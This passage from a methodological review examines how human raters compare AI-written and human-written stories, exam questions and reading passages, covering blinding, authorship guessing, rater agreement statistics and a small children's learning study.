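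On a scale from 0 to 10, Moravia's story averaged 6.83 and the two by ChatGPT-4o averaged 7.33 and 7.42. Farrell describes the differences as modest, and they are too small to show a preference. Scores for each story typically varied by about two points between readers, so with 18 readers the margin of error on a half-point gap is more than a point either way. Readers praised the humour and dialogue in Moravia's story but complained about its pace. They called the ChatGPT stories fluid and emotionally effective but sometimes clichéd or moralistic. Moravia's story reminded one reader of the English novelist Nick Hornby, while ChatGPT's reminded others of the Italian writers Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino.

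The choice of stories also favoured ChatGPT. Farrell took the two ChatGPT stories from an earlier test, where they were the ones translation students had most often mistaken for human work. Farrell chose the Moravia story, by contrast, because it was short and dated from 1954, long before a program could have helped write it.

The blinding mostly worked, as only one volunteer mentioned AI. Farrell lives in Mortara, and at least two of the volunteers, including this one, knew about his research on AI text. She taught French at a university and regularly checked students' work for AI. She identified both ChatGPT stories and gave them 5 and 7.

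The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a much larger test on his blog. Readers rated eight fantasy stories of about 350 words for quality and classified them as human or AI, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote one each, and ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reports that the highest-rated story was by AI and that the AI stories also scored higher on average. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

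Lawrence points out that the four authors mostly write long series, so flash fiction isn't their strength. He expects AI to do worse as stories get longer. He also says the test wasn't scientifically rigorous.

Its main weakness is that the voters chose to take part and were mostly people who already followed a fantasy author. AI Central puts the number of voters at 964, but Lawrence gives about 3,000 votes on the source of the first story, falling to 1,129 on the rating of the eighth. Either figure makes random error among voters very small. More than half of those who began had left by the last story, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. A sizeable majority correctly thought that Lawrence's own story was by a person, which may only mean that his fans recognised his style.

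When readers rate a story and guess its source together, each answer can also influence the other. One commenter on Lawrence's post wanted the weakest stories to be by AI and had to resist labeling them that way. Another thought Wurts's human-written story was bad in the way they associated with AI.

Researchers can measure how much the author matters by having the same texts rated under several designs. Marco and colleagues had 68 readers compare film synopses written by their fine-tuned BART model with synopses by ordinary writers. BART's synopses scored 2.11 overall and the human ones 1.85, although the human ones scored higher on creativity. The experiment also had a "revealed" variant and an "AI only" variant. Comparing hidden and revealed ratings of the same synopsis measures the effect of the label, and comparing its ratings in a mixed set and an AI-only set shows whether reading human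 work alongside it raises or lowers its ratings.

### How well raters guess

Raters can't mark a text down because of its author if they can't tell who wrote it. Sears and Weisberg ran two further experiments to test whether people can tell. The 905 participants each read one human and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

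The 39% accuracy is worse than chance, though the abstract describes the results as no better than chance. If the 905 people were split evenly between the two experiments, the 95% interval for that experiment is roughly 34% to 44%. Readers who saw no difference between the stories would have been right about half the time, so these readers must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Weisberg suggests that the public underestimates AI because people assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who assumes this will credit the story they find more absorbing to the person. The 13-point gap between the two experiments is too large to be random error among readers, so accuracy probably depended on the stories or the instructions.

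Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, found a similar mixture. He gave the same three stories to 69 translators in Milan, told them that none, some or all might be machine-generated, and asked them to score each from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). The averages were near the middle of the scale, at 4.78 for Moravia's story and 4.22 and 5.61 for ChatGPT's, but the scores for each story had a standard deviation of about 4, so many translators were confident and contradicted each other.

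Of the 68 translators who scored all three stories, 11 clearly separated Moravia's from the others and identified the authors correctly. Farrell calculates that guessing would produce 11 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and concludes that these translators were using skill. His calculation assumes that a guessing translator would consider none, one, two or three human stories equally likely. He acknowledges that the figure rises to about 13% if translators assumed at least one story was human.

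Another nine translators took Moravia's story for the machine's and both ChatGPT stories for human work. A translator who was guessing would be as likely to make that mistake as to get the right answer, so 11 against 9 is weak evidence of skill. But the two groups together make 20 translators, nearly twice the 11 or so that Farrell's assumptions predict. Translators did notice that Moravia's story was different, but they disagreed about whether the difference marked it as human or machine-written.

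Several translators also pointed to English habits in ChatGPT's Italian, such as a possessive ("his desk") where an Italian writer would often omit it. None of the library readers mentioned this. The translators' training may explain the difference, but so may their task, since people trying to spot machine-written text read differently from people reading for pleasure. That is a good reason to ask raters about the source only after they have scored the texts.

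Other groups of raters are much harder to blind. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* recognised most of the GPT stories, and Ismayilzada's experts did far better than the non-experts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in a paper on how well regular ChatGPT users spot machine-written prose, asked people to classify 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article.

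Experience with AI seems to help people guess the author more than experience with literature does. In Sears and Weisberg's experiments, people who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not. This is a problem for research on writing because professional writers and editors are increasingly likely to use these models, so a panel of them may include several people who recognise a chatbot's style within a paragraph.

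Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people identified the source of justifications for moral and other choices more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not tell human-written texts from generated ones. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, perhaps because long rating sessions tire people. But the average participant judged only about two texts, so this finding comes from very few people.

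AI detectors are not a good substitute for human guesses about authorship. Farrell ran the three Italian stories through a detector called Plagramme, which gave Moravia's 17% and ChatGPT's 83% and 94%. It separated them easily, but the translators as a group did not. A low detector score suggests that a text lacks obvious signs of AI, but a high one doesn't show that raters noticed any.

### How a guess becomes a verdict on AI

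Suppose that an AI text and a human text are equally good, and that raters take some points off anything they believe to be by AI. If raters are equally suspicious of both texts, the penalty cancels out. If they suspect the AI text more often, it loses points that have nothing to do with its quality. Let *L* be the number of points that a rater takes off for believing a text is by AI, *p* the share of raters who believe this of the AI text, and *q* the share who wrongly believe it of the human text. Then:

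observed lead of the AI text = real lead − *L* × (*p* − *q*)

The empathy study puts *L* at roughly 0.3 points. If 80% of raters recognise the AI text and 20% mistake the human text for AI, the distortion is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18 points, enough to reverse the result when two texts score almost the same.

Guesses about authorship are less likely to fully explain larger gaps in ratings. Even if Ismayilzada's experts had identified every story correctly (*p* − *q* = 1), a penalty of 0.3 points would explain only about a quarter of the 1.25-point lead they gave the human stories for creativity. The penalty would have to be about four times as large to explain the whole lead. This is possible, since experts may feel more strongly about AI than the general public, but the empathy study gives no reason to expect it.

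The distortion can also help the model. In the Sears and Weisberg experiment where readers took the ChatGPT story for AI in 39% of cases and the human story in 61%, *p* − *q* is −0.22. With such readers, a label effect of 3% would give the ChatGPT stories a bonus of about 0.7% in an unlabelled test. That is far smaller than the 6% by which readers preferred them for quality, so mistaken guesses are unlikely to explain why ChatGPT's stories did well.

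Pairwise comparisons are more vulnerable because a rater has to choose one text, so a small penalty can decide a close choice. Suppose raters would split evenly on quality, but a quarter of them recognise the AI text and always vote against it. The other three-quarters split evenly, so the AI text wins 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the choices. The result would look like a clear human advantage in quality, even though there was none.

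In the style study, experts' guesses about the source may have affected their votes. The Pangram detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which the experts liked much better. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removed the stylistic quirks that readers disliked. But experts who knew those quirks may also have recognised the prompted excerpts as AI and voted against them for that reason. Both explanations fit the same votes, and only asking each judge to guess the source could help separate them.

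Even when raters guess the source, it is hard to tell whether the guess affected the rating, since raters may guess "AI" because they disliked the text. If raters had no prejudice but assumed that anything bad was written by a machine, their guesses and ratings would still be closely related, and a researcher could easily mistake this for bias. The comments on Lawrence's post suggest that ratings and beliefs about the source can each influence the other. Some readers judged the source by the quality, and some tried to stop their hopes about the source from affecting their judgment.

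### Checking the blinding

The order of the questions matters most. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* is a good model, although its texts were moral arguments and not stories. Participants first compared the quality of passages without knowing that a computer had written some of them. The researchers then asked participants which group of people they thought had written the passages. Only seven participants (2.5%) suspected AI unprompted, while 153 thought the authors were undergraduates, who had written half the passages. The researchers waited until after these questions to reveal that AI was involved and ask for source guesses.

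This order keeps the guess from influencing the rating and measures unprompted suspicion, the kind that affects ratings in a blind test. The 2.5% is probably lower than a similar study would find today. It also doesn't apply to studies where raters know from the start that some texts are by AI, as they did in *A Confederacy of Models*.

Clinical trials have a standard way to summarise the guesses. At the end of a trial, researchers may ask patients whether they think they had the drug or the placebo. Bang, Ni and Davis proposed an index in 2004 that researchers calculate separately for each group:

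blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

An index of 0 means that correct and wrong guesses balance, as they would if people guessed at random. An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and −1 that everyone guessed wrongly. Here is an invented example with 100 raters for each kind of story:

| Story | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Didn't know | Index |
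|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4 |
| By a person | 30 | 50 | 20 | (50 − 30) / 100 = 0.2 |

Calculating the index separately for human and AI texts matters because overall accuracy can hide a strong bias. If raters label every text "human", they are right about every human text and wrong about every AI text. Overall accuracy is 50%, which looks like perfect blinding, but the two indices are 1 and −1. This pattern doesn't harm the comparison, because raters believe the same thing about every text. If both indices are well above 0, raters are telling the texts apart, which threatens the comparison.

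When equal shares of raters answer "don't know" for both kinds of text, the average of the two indices equals the *p* − *q* in the earlier formula. In the invented example that average is 0.3, so a penalty of 0.3 points would distort the comparison by about 0.09 points. Publishing the two indices would therefore let readers work out how much of a reported gap prejudice could explain.

Excluding raters who guessed the author correctly can make the comparison less accurate. If people tend to attribute texts they dislike to AI, the raters who correctly identify an AI text are disproportionately those who disliked it. Excluding them raises the model's average rating even if nobody was prejudiced against AI. Medical trials have the same problem, because patients who get better tend to guess that they had the real drug. Partly for this reason, CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting clinical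 trials, dropped its request for tests of blinding in 2010.

Some checks avoid the problem by not relying on raters' own guesses about the texts they rated. For example, a separate panel can guess the source of every text, and researchers can then compare the ratings of texts that were easy to identify with those that were hard. If AI texts lose to human ones only when the panel can spot them, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation, though easily spotted texts may also be worse. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram scores in a similar way.

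A cleaner check is to randomize what raters believe. Researchers can tell a random half of the raters that some of the texts are by AI and tell the other half nothing. If the AI texts do relatively worse among the raters who were told, suspicion is affecting the ratings. Researchers can also show the same texts with true and false labels to an extra group of raters, which measures *L* directly for those texts and that kind of rater instead of relying on another study's estimate. An expert panel could do this with its own members, but experts are expensive and a small panel would measure the penalty only roughly. If *L* were uncertain by half a point and *p* − *q* were 0.6, the correction would be uncertain by 0.3 points, more than half the gap between Moravia's story and either of ChatGPT's in Farrell's library test.

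## Panels rating educational questions and reading passages

Teachers judge a question or reading passage by whether it will work in class, so a panel of teachers needs different criteria from a panel of fiction readers. A well-written question can still fail because pupils can answer it without reading the passage, or can't answer it at all. Most published comparisons of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models no newer than GPT-4. Several took their human-written material from an existing exam or workbook instead of asking people to write something new.

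### What raters are asked

In *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels* (Scaria, Chenna and Subramani, 2024), raters evaluate each question with an unusually explicit checklist, answering up to nine items in a fixed order. They judge whether the question is understandable, on topic, grammatical and clear, and if it is only more or less clear, whether they can reword it. They also judge whether it gives students enough information to answer it, whether answering it matters for the topic, and whether they would use it in a course. Raters stop at a serious failure because the later items would be pointless. For example, a teacher would not use an incomprehensible question.

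For the last item, raters judge how much thinking the question requires, using Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals with six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. After a passage about earthworms, pupils can answer "What do earthworms eat?" by remembering a fact, but they have to work out the answer to "What would happen to a garden without earthworms?" Researchers who write for children also ask whether the vocabulary and subject suit the age group.

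A question can do well on one criterion at the expense of another. More demanding questions tend to go further beyond the text, which can make them less relevant and harder to answer. Asking "Would you use it?" lets raters weigh these criteria together, but the answer also depends on the rater's course, since a teacher who already has plenty of recall questions may not need another good one.

### Why open-ended questions are harder to judge

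A rater can check much of a multiple-choice question against the text. Exactly one option should be right, and the wrong ones, called distractors, should tempt a pupil who hasn't understood. An open-ended question has no answer key, so the rater has to imagine what a class would say. Its value also depends on the other questions asked, because five good questions about the same paragraph make a poor set.

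Agreement figures support this only in part, and they need careful reading. The two experts in the study by Scaria and colleagues had both taught the subject, data science, to large graduate classes. For the questions from the simplest prompt, they gave the same answer on whether a question was understandable 99.6% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.67. Both said yes so often that chance alone would have produced about 98.8% agreement:

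kappa = (0.996 − 0.988) / (1 − 0.988) ≈ 0.67

The experts agreed 90% of the time on whether they would use the question, with a kappa of 0.58. Their kappa for the Bloom's level was 0.83, so they judged depth of thinking quite consistently when choosing among six named levels. This kappa was weighted, so near misses lowered it only slightly. The task may also have been fairly easy, because a question's wording often indicates its level and the experts only classified questions that had passed the earlier checks.

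### Questions from Indian school textbooks

Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Prompt-based Techniques for Generating School-Level Questions*, ran a much larger comparison that included human questions. They built EduProbe, a collection of 3,502 short passages with questions, from Indian textbooks for grades 6 to 12 in history, geography, economics, environmental studies and science. Two graduate students wrote a reference question for each passage and picked out a long cue of about seven words and a short cue of about two. For a passage on purchasing power parity, a way of comparing what different currencies can buy, the reference question was "What does purchasing power parity do?"

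Six models wrote questions from the passages with the long cue, the short cue or no cue. Two were general OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 (2022) and GPT-3.5, which received only a prompt. The other four were smaller models, including T5 and MBART, that the team fine-tuned on EduProbe. Two high-school teachers who had not written the reference questions wrote questions from the same passages and cues. They worked together and agreed on each question, so the human baseline represents a single pair, as in Mathemyths, and the teachers had more opportunity to improve a first idea than a model answering once.

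Another two teachers and three high-school students then each rated 1,800 questions, 100 for each combination of model and cue type. They scored every question from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including appropriateness (whether the question made sense by itself), complexity (how much thought an answer would take) and novelty (how far the question differed from the reference question). The table compares the teachers' questions with those of Text-Davinci-003, the strongest model overall.

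| Criterion | Long cue: teachers | Long cue: Davinci | Short cue: teachers | Short cue: Davinci | No cue: teachers | No cue: Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 4.95 | 4.91 | 4.94 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 4.90 |
| Appropriateness | 4.97 | 4.70 | 4.95 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.61 |
| Relevance | 4.48 | 4.26 | 4.43 | 4.31 | 4.29 | 4.18 |
| Complexity | 3.98 | 3.97 | 4.16 | 4.12 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
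| Novelty | 3.10 | 3.73 | 4.08 | 3.93 | 4.25 | 4.05 |

The teachers scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were novelty with the long cue and complexity with no cue, and GPT-3.5 beat the teachers on the same two.

The novelty result probably reflects how the researchers defined the criterion. For a passage on medieval India, the long cue was "the contribution of the medieval period to Indian history". The obvious question to write from that cue matches the reference question almost word for word, so a teacher who follows the cue loses points for novelty. Consistent with this, the teachers' novelty score rose from 3.10 with the long cue to 4.08 with the short one and 4.25 with none, while the overlap between their questions and the reference questions fell by about half. Even MBART, which wrote questions such as "What does rupee purchasing power parity do for people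 living in economics?" and which the raters placed far behind on everything else, scored 3.28 for novelty with the long cue.

The complexity result is also doubtful evidence of quality. Given the passage on purchasing power parity and no cue, Text-Davinci-003 asked in 39 words how the measure could be expanded to promote sustainable development, reduce inequality and foster international cooperation. The two-sentence passage covers none of this. The question would take effort to answer, but a pupil could not answer it from the passage, and none of the five criteria measured whether a question was answerable. The lead was only 0.12 points, and Maity and colleagues give averages without standard deviations or significance tests.

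They don't say whether the raters knew who wrote each question. Hiding the source would have been difficult, because a question that long stands out when the reference questions average seven words.

The raters' agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 for grammaticality, 0.43 for appropriateness, 0.44 for relevance, 0.39 for complexity and 0.32 for novelty. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores and treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so the raters may have been closer than these figures suggest. *MIRROR* (Deroy, Maity and Sarkar, 2024), a later study of model judges, had three educators rate questions by GPT-3.5 on the same criteria. These educators agreed more on every criterion, with kappas from 0.45 for novelty to 0.67 for grammaticality, perhaps because their panel included no pupils. In both studies agreement was lowest on novelty and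 next lowest on complexity, the two criteria on which models had beaten the teachers.

### Passages for reading tests

Reading tests need passages as well as questions, and test developers in Luxembourg told researchers that adapting a published text for young pupils normally takes a few days. Two studies compared GPT-written passages with passages from existing assessments and got conflicting results for stories.

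In *Generating Reading Assessment Passages Using a Large Language Model*, Bezirhan and von Davier (2024) used text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, to write passages, but not questions, like those in the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS), which tests fourth-graders in many countries every five years. The human baseline was three original PIRLS passages: a story about a brave sheep and informational texts about ants and Antarctica. The model wrote about bees, the Amazon and a rabbit called Coco, often with an original passage as an example. The researchers kept passages similar in difficulty to the originals, and three editors reviewed them for grammar, coherence and factual accuracy.

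Bezirhan and von Davier recruited 150 raters from Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of three surveys. All had a bachelor's degree and a job in education. They rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "This story can engage children to answer questions." The researchers put each generated informational passage in a survey with the original it had not been modelled on, so that raters would not notice that one passage imitated another. They report no measure of agreement between raters.

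Raters found the original informational passages slightly more coherent. For example, 94% found the original passage about ants coherent, compared with 84% for the passage about bees. With two groups of 50, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 12 points either way, so the difference may be due to chance. The gap between the Amazon and Antarctica passages was seven points.

The model did better on the stories. Of the 50 raters who read both, 47 (94%) thought the rabbit story could engage children and 37 (74%) thought the sheep story could. The paper doesn't report how many raters accepted both stories. In the case least favourable to the model, all three raters who rejected the rabbit story accepted the sheep story, so 13 accepted only the rabbit story and 3 accepted only the sheep story. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. These raters almost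 certainly found the rabbit story more engaging, but the comparison covers only one pair of stories.

Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner (2025), in *Evaluating AI-generated vs. human-written reading comprehension passages*, found the opposite for stories. In spring 2024, they used GPT-4 to write German passages for fifth-graders in Luxembourg's national school tests. The human baseline was one story and one informative text that a test developer had already written. A specialist at the testing centre helped turn them into instructions for GPT-4 that specified structure, length, vocabulary and sentence connectors. GPT-4 wrote a story and an informative text from the instructions alone (zero-shot), and another of each with the human text as an example (one-shot). A specialist chose each passage from several drafts and did not edit it.

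The human and GPT-4 texts therefore met the same specification, but the researchers had derived it from the human texts, so any choice the human writer made by instinct became a rule for GPT-4.

The 89 raters were mostly native German speakers, and 34 had experience of teaching or developing tests. They didn't know which texts were by GPT-4. They responded to 15 statements about each text, covering readability, correctness, coherence, engagement and suitability for a reading test, and then guessed who wrote it.

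| Text | Written by | Average rating (of 5) | Raters who thought it was by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Test developer | 4.41 | 26% |
| Story | GPT-4, zero-shot | 4.20 | 42% |
| Story | GPT-4, one-shot | 4.11 | 47% |
| Informative | Test developer | 4.28 | 33% |
| Informative | GPT-4, zero-shot | 4.21 | 49% |
| Informative | GPT-4, one-shot | 4.45 | 31% |

The human story was rated significantly more readable than both of GPT-4's stories, and it also scored higher than the one-shot story on engagement, coherence and suitability. Among the informative texts, GPT-4's one-shot text had the highest average, but its lead over the human text was significant only on readability, where it was a quarter of a point. The experienced raters' scores did not differ significantly from the other raters' scores.

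These gaps are small, and the raters had little room to show larger ones because every text averaged above 4. Each combination of text type and method had only one text. GPT-4's best text was about earthworms and the human one about whales, so the raters may have preferred one topic, or one draft, to the other. The conflict with the PIRLS result for stories could have the same cause. The procedures also differed. Bezirhan and von Davier built the rabbit story in stages, feeding each part back to the model with further instructions, while GPT-4 wrote its stories in one go.

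Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner point out that no text's author was correctly identified by a majority of raters. But raters could answer that they were undecided, and between 15% and 26% did. Of those who chose an answer for the human story, 65% were right. Raters gave their three lowest ratings to the three texts they suspected most. They may have marked down texts that seemed to be by AI, or assumed that weaker texts were by AI. If the penalty for suspected AI authorship was 0.3 points, as in the empathy study, suspicion would account for about 0.06 of the 0.30-point gap between the human and one-shot stories.

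The researchers report high values of Cronbach's alpha, from 0.71 to 0.89, meaning that each person gave similar scores to statements meant to measure the same quality, such as coherence. Alpha doesn't measure whether different people agreed about a text, and the paper doesn't report how much they did.

### Existing exam items as the human baseline

Using human-written questions from a published exam is easy and sets a realistic standard, but it compares a model's draft with a finished product. Shin and Lee (2023), in *Can ChatGPT make reading comprehension testing items on par with human experts?*, took five English reading passages with multiple-choice questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam, the CSAT. They pasted each into ChatGPT and asked for a new passage and question of the same type. When the result's structure didn't match the original's, they revised the prompt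 and tried again.

The 50 raters were 38 students training to be English teachers and 12 working teachers and professors. They knew only that they were evaluating exam items. For each question type, they saw the CSAT item and the ChatGPT item in random order and scored each from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | CSAT | ChatGPT | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural flow of the passage | 4.43 | 4.31 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
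| Natural English | 4.38 | 4.30 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Attractiveness of the answer options | 4.19 | 3.73 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Overall quality of the item | 4.18 | 3.88 | 0.12 to 0.47 |

Shin and Lee used a stricter significance threshold because they ran four tests, and only the last two gaps meet it. So ChatGPT could write a passage about as natural as the exam's, but its questions were worse. Raters made 22 comments about weak distractors in its items and only 3 negative comments about the options in the CSAT items. One teacher thought that an option ChatGPT had intended as wrong could also be correct. *From Model to Classroom*, which evaluated generated questions for Portuguese pupils, also found ambiguity about the right answer in newer models' questions, and occasional questions in an unintended variety of Portuguese.

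The working teachers gave the CSAT and ChatGPT items the same score for overall quality, 3.44. The entire gap on that criterion came from the trainees, who gave the CSAT items 4.39 and ChatGPT's 4.00. There were few working teachers, so their tie is weak evidence. But the trainees were the most likely to have recognised the CSAT items, since they had probably sat the exam a few years earlier and practised on past papers. The test was not blind for any trainee who recognised an official item.

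The intervals in the table reflect only uncertainty about raters. Five items from each source is a very small sample of what ChatGPT or the exam board can produce, and the researchers give no figure for agreement between raters.

A published baseline can also be easy to beat. *Evaluating Reading Comprehension Exercises Generated by LLMs* (2023) describes a system that used ChatGPT to write English reading exercises for Chinese middle schools. These exercises scored higher than existing human-written ones. According to Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner, the raters were nine college students and 364 native English speakers. Native speakers may be poor judges of such exercises, because they may find the simple sentences that textbook writers use for learners dull or unnatural.

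Having people write new questions to a shared framework avoids both problems. For *Comparative Study of GenAI (ChatGPT) vs. Human in Generating Multiple Choice Questions* (Lam, Chu and colleagues, 2024), people and ChatGPT wrote questions to fit the PIRLS framework, which sets out the kinds of reading the test covers. Four assessors scored 16 multiple-choice questions for clarity, appropriateness, suitability and fit with the framework, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT's questions were hard to distinguish from the human ones.

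The study is too small to support a claim of equal quality. Its abstract doesn't make clear whether there were 16 questions in total or 16 each from humans and the LLM, and it doesn't report rater agreement. With either number, even a much larger panel could easily miss a medium-sized difference, as in the Mathemyths test.

Overall scores may also have concealed weaknesses in particular types of question. Wen and Chu (2025), in *Using generative AI for reading question creation based on PIRLS 2011 framework*, evaluated 20 questions that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote about one story. The model did well on factual questions but poorly on those that required inference or evaluation. Detailed instructions improved questions that asked pupils to interpret and integrate ideas. The framework covers all these question types, so a set of mostly factual questions would overstate the model's ability.

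### Ratings without human questions, and guesses without ratings

Scaria and colleagues studied only model-written questions, so their results don't compare models with human writers. Five models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4, each wrote one question for every combination of 17 topics from a graduate data science course, six Bloom's levels and five prompts. Two experts rated the resulting 2,550 questions in random order, knowing only the topic of each. Both rated 78% of the questions as high quality, and 66% of those matched the Bloom's level that the prompt had asked for.

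These results are useful to a teacher deciding whether to try such a tool, and to a researcher choosing between prompts. They don't show whether the models write better or worse questions than teachers do, because the experts rated no human questions. Strict experts reject some of what their colleagues write, so human questions might have passed 95% of the time, or 70%. The 78% also includes questions that the experts considered only more or less clear and then reworded, so it measures how many were usable after light editing. Mixing in a hundred human questions on the same topics would have taken little extra work and allowed the comparison with teachers.

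In *A ChatGPT-Based Approach for Questions Generation in Higher Education*, Vu, Truong and colleagues (2024) mixed corporate finance questions by ChatGPT 3.5 with questions from a workbook published by their own university, the Banking Academy of Vietnam. In a "Blind test", 91 lecturers and students looked at 15 questions and judged only whether a person or ChatGPT had written each one.

Lecturers got 13.5 out of 15 right on average. Students who had completed the course got 8.1, those taking it 7.0 and those who had not taken it 6.7. Guessing would give 7.5. The paper's text doesn't give the number of lecturers or a figure for agreement, and an average of 13.5 could come from as few as two lecturers. The lecturers may have detected something in ChatGPT's writing, but they may also have remembered the workbook's questions from teaching with it.

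This test measures whether ChatGPT's questions resemble those in a workbook, although Vu and colleagues present it as an evaluation of quality and treat the questions that people mistook for human work as ChatGPT's best. A very good question can be obviously written by a model, and a dull one can pass as human because the workbook's own questions are dull. About 69% of participants attributed ChatGPT's question on the time value of money to a person, but that doesn't show that the question would help a lecturer find out what students had understood.

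The team learned more about quality from checking the questions before the test. It removed 74 of the 390 generated questions because they were duplicates or gave too little information to solve. Among the calculation exercises, 28% lacked necessary information, such as the ordering cost in a problem about the best order size. A participant who is only guessing the author has no reason to work through the calculation and notice what is missing.

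Lecturers can't always tell which questions are AI-generated. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise AI-generated material, describes a 2025 experiment by Cardia and colleagues in which seven university instructors tried to tell two sets of questions apart. Their accuracy was close to chance. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students recognised their instructors' questions about as well as those written with the help of AI. Neither result shows which questions were better.

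### Few recent tests of open-ended questions

Few blind comparisons of open-ended questions date from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies mostly deal with multiple-choice items, passages or tutoring, so the evidence from human raters on open-ended questions still comes mainly from EduProbe and from tests inside children's story systems. Except for Colin, these used models from 2023 or earlier, so the teachers' lead in EduProbe may not hold for the models of late 2026.

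*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes the closest recent work, a contest in which systems had to write a set of questions about each section of a text. The texts came from textbooks, lectures, fact-checks and other material in four languages. For some of the material, the organisers also had questions that its creators had already written, though not to the contest's brief. These were compared with questions from two entries built on small open models and from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

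The organisers first scored the sets automatically on relevance, coverage of the text and variety, and ranked the four sources from 1 to 4. Each source's average rank was between 2.47 and 2.50, almost exactly the 2.5 that random ranking would give. Then another language model, acting as a student preparing for an oral exam, ranked the sets in groups of three. It put GPT-4.1-nano's questions first and the creators' second on all four criteria. However, the organisers had used the test material to fix problems in the GPT-4.1-nano system.

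Šindelář and Bojar planned to read a small sample of the questions themselves and correct the model's clear mistakes. They found the sets "very diverse and therefore difficult to compare" and made mostly small changes. On that sample, one contest entry ranked above the creators' questions. The paper doesn't describe hiding the source of the questions during this check or measure agreement between human raters, so the check doesn't establish whether the creators' questions were better.

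The raters had difficulty partly because they were judging whole sets of questions. One set may cover every section with simple questions while another has three searching ones about the main idea, and a student might need either. Raters could compare single questions about the same paragraph more easily, but then nobody would judge coverage. A study could have raters do both in separate steps, or tell them what the set is for, such as revision or a class discussion.

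*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) reports a blind comparison of tutoring, a closely related kind of teaching. Educators compared excerpts from text-only tutoring conversations by people and by a model without knowing which was which. Most thought the model matched or outperformed the human tutors on several measures of teaching quality. Tutors ask many open-ended questions, but the educators could also see the students' replies, which makes a question much easier to judge than it would be by itself.

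## What learners do with AI-written stories and questions

A smaller group of studies gave AI-written stories and questions to learners and recorded what they did, rather than asking adults to imagine how a class would respond. They suggest that adults' ratings help catch errors and unclear wording but are a poor guide to how hard a question will be. Few of the studies measured learning, and the one that compared an AI storyteller with a human one was too small to show whether children learned equally well from both.

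### The Mathemyths children's study

After evaluators compared GPT-4's stories with the graduate students', Zhang and colleagues tried Mathemyths with 35 children aged four to eight in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 19 children to make up stories with the program, which talked through a speaker, and 16 with a trained research assistant, who followed a strict protocol that fixed how many mathematical words to use. Each child made up two stories, which took about 12 minutes in all.

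Before and after the stories, each child answered 24 spoken questions, four for each of the six mathematical words. The child had to define the word, name it from its definition, choose it for a real-life situation and use it to describe a picture of fruit. The maximum score was 36.

| Measure | With Mathemyths | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Test score before | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| Test score after | 19.5 | 18.3 |
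| Replies such as "I don't know" | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| Story ideas per turn | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Happy telling stories with this partner (five-point scale) | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Comfortable with this partner | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Wants to tell another story | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Scores rose by 2.3 points on average, a statistically significant gain. Children gained 2.4 points with Mathemyths and 2.2 with the research assistant, and Zhang and colleagues call the two results comparable. The published statistics allow a rough check of how much that word can bear. The F value for the overall gain is 17.0, so its standard error is about 2.3 / √17.0, or 0.55 points. With 35 children, individual gains therefore had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups is:

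2.04 × 3.3 × √(1/19 + 1/16) ≈ 2.3

Children's gains with Mathemyths and with a person differed by 0.2 points, give or take 2.3. If children had gained about 2 points less from Mathemyths, which is nearly the whole benefit, the study would probably not have detected it. The result therefore doesn't show that Mathemyths works as well as a person, just as the evaluators' choices between stories don't show that the stories are equally good.

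The test may also have taught the children something. They answered almost the same questions twice, and the first time, a child who couldn't name a word chose from three options. No group took both tests without making up stories in between, so nobody knows how much scores would have risen anyway.

Zhang and colleagues report one advantage for Mathemyths. Its group improved from 2.7 to 3.4 on the six definition questions, while the other group stayed at 2.8. But the researchers tested each group's improvement separately, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the gains differ. A difference of 0.6 points between such small groups could easily be chance.

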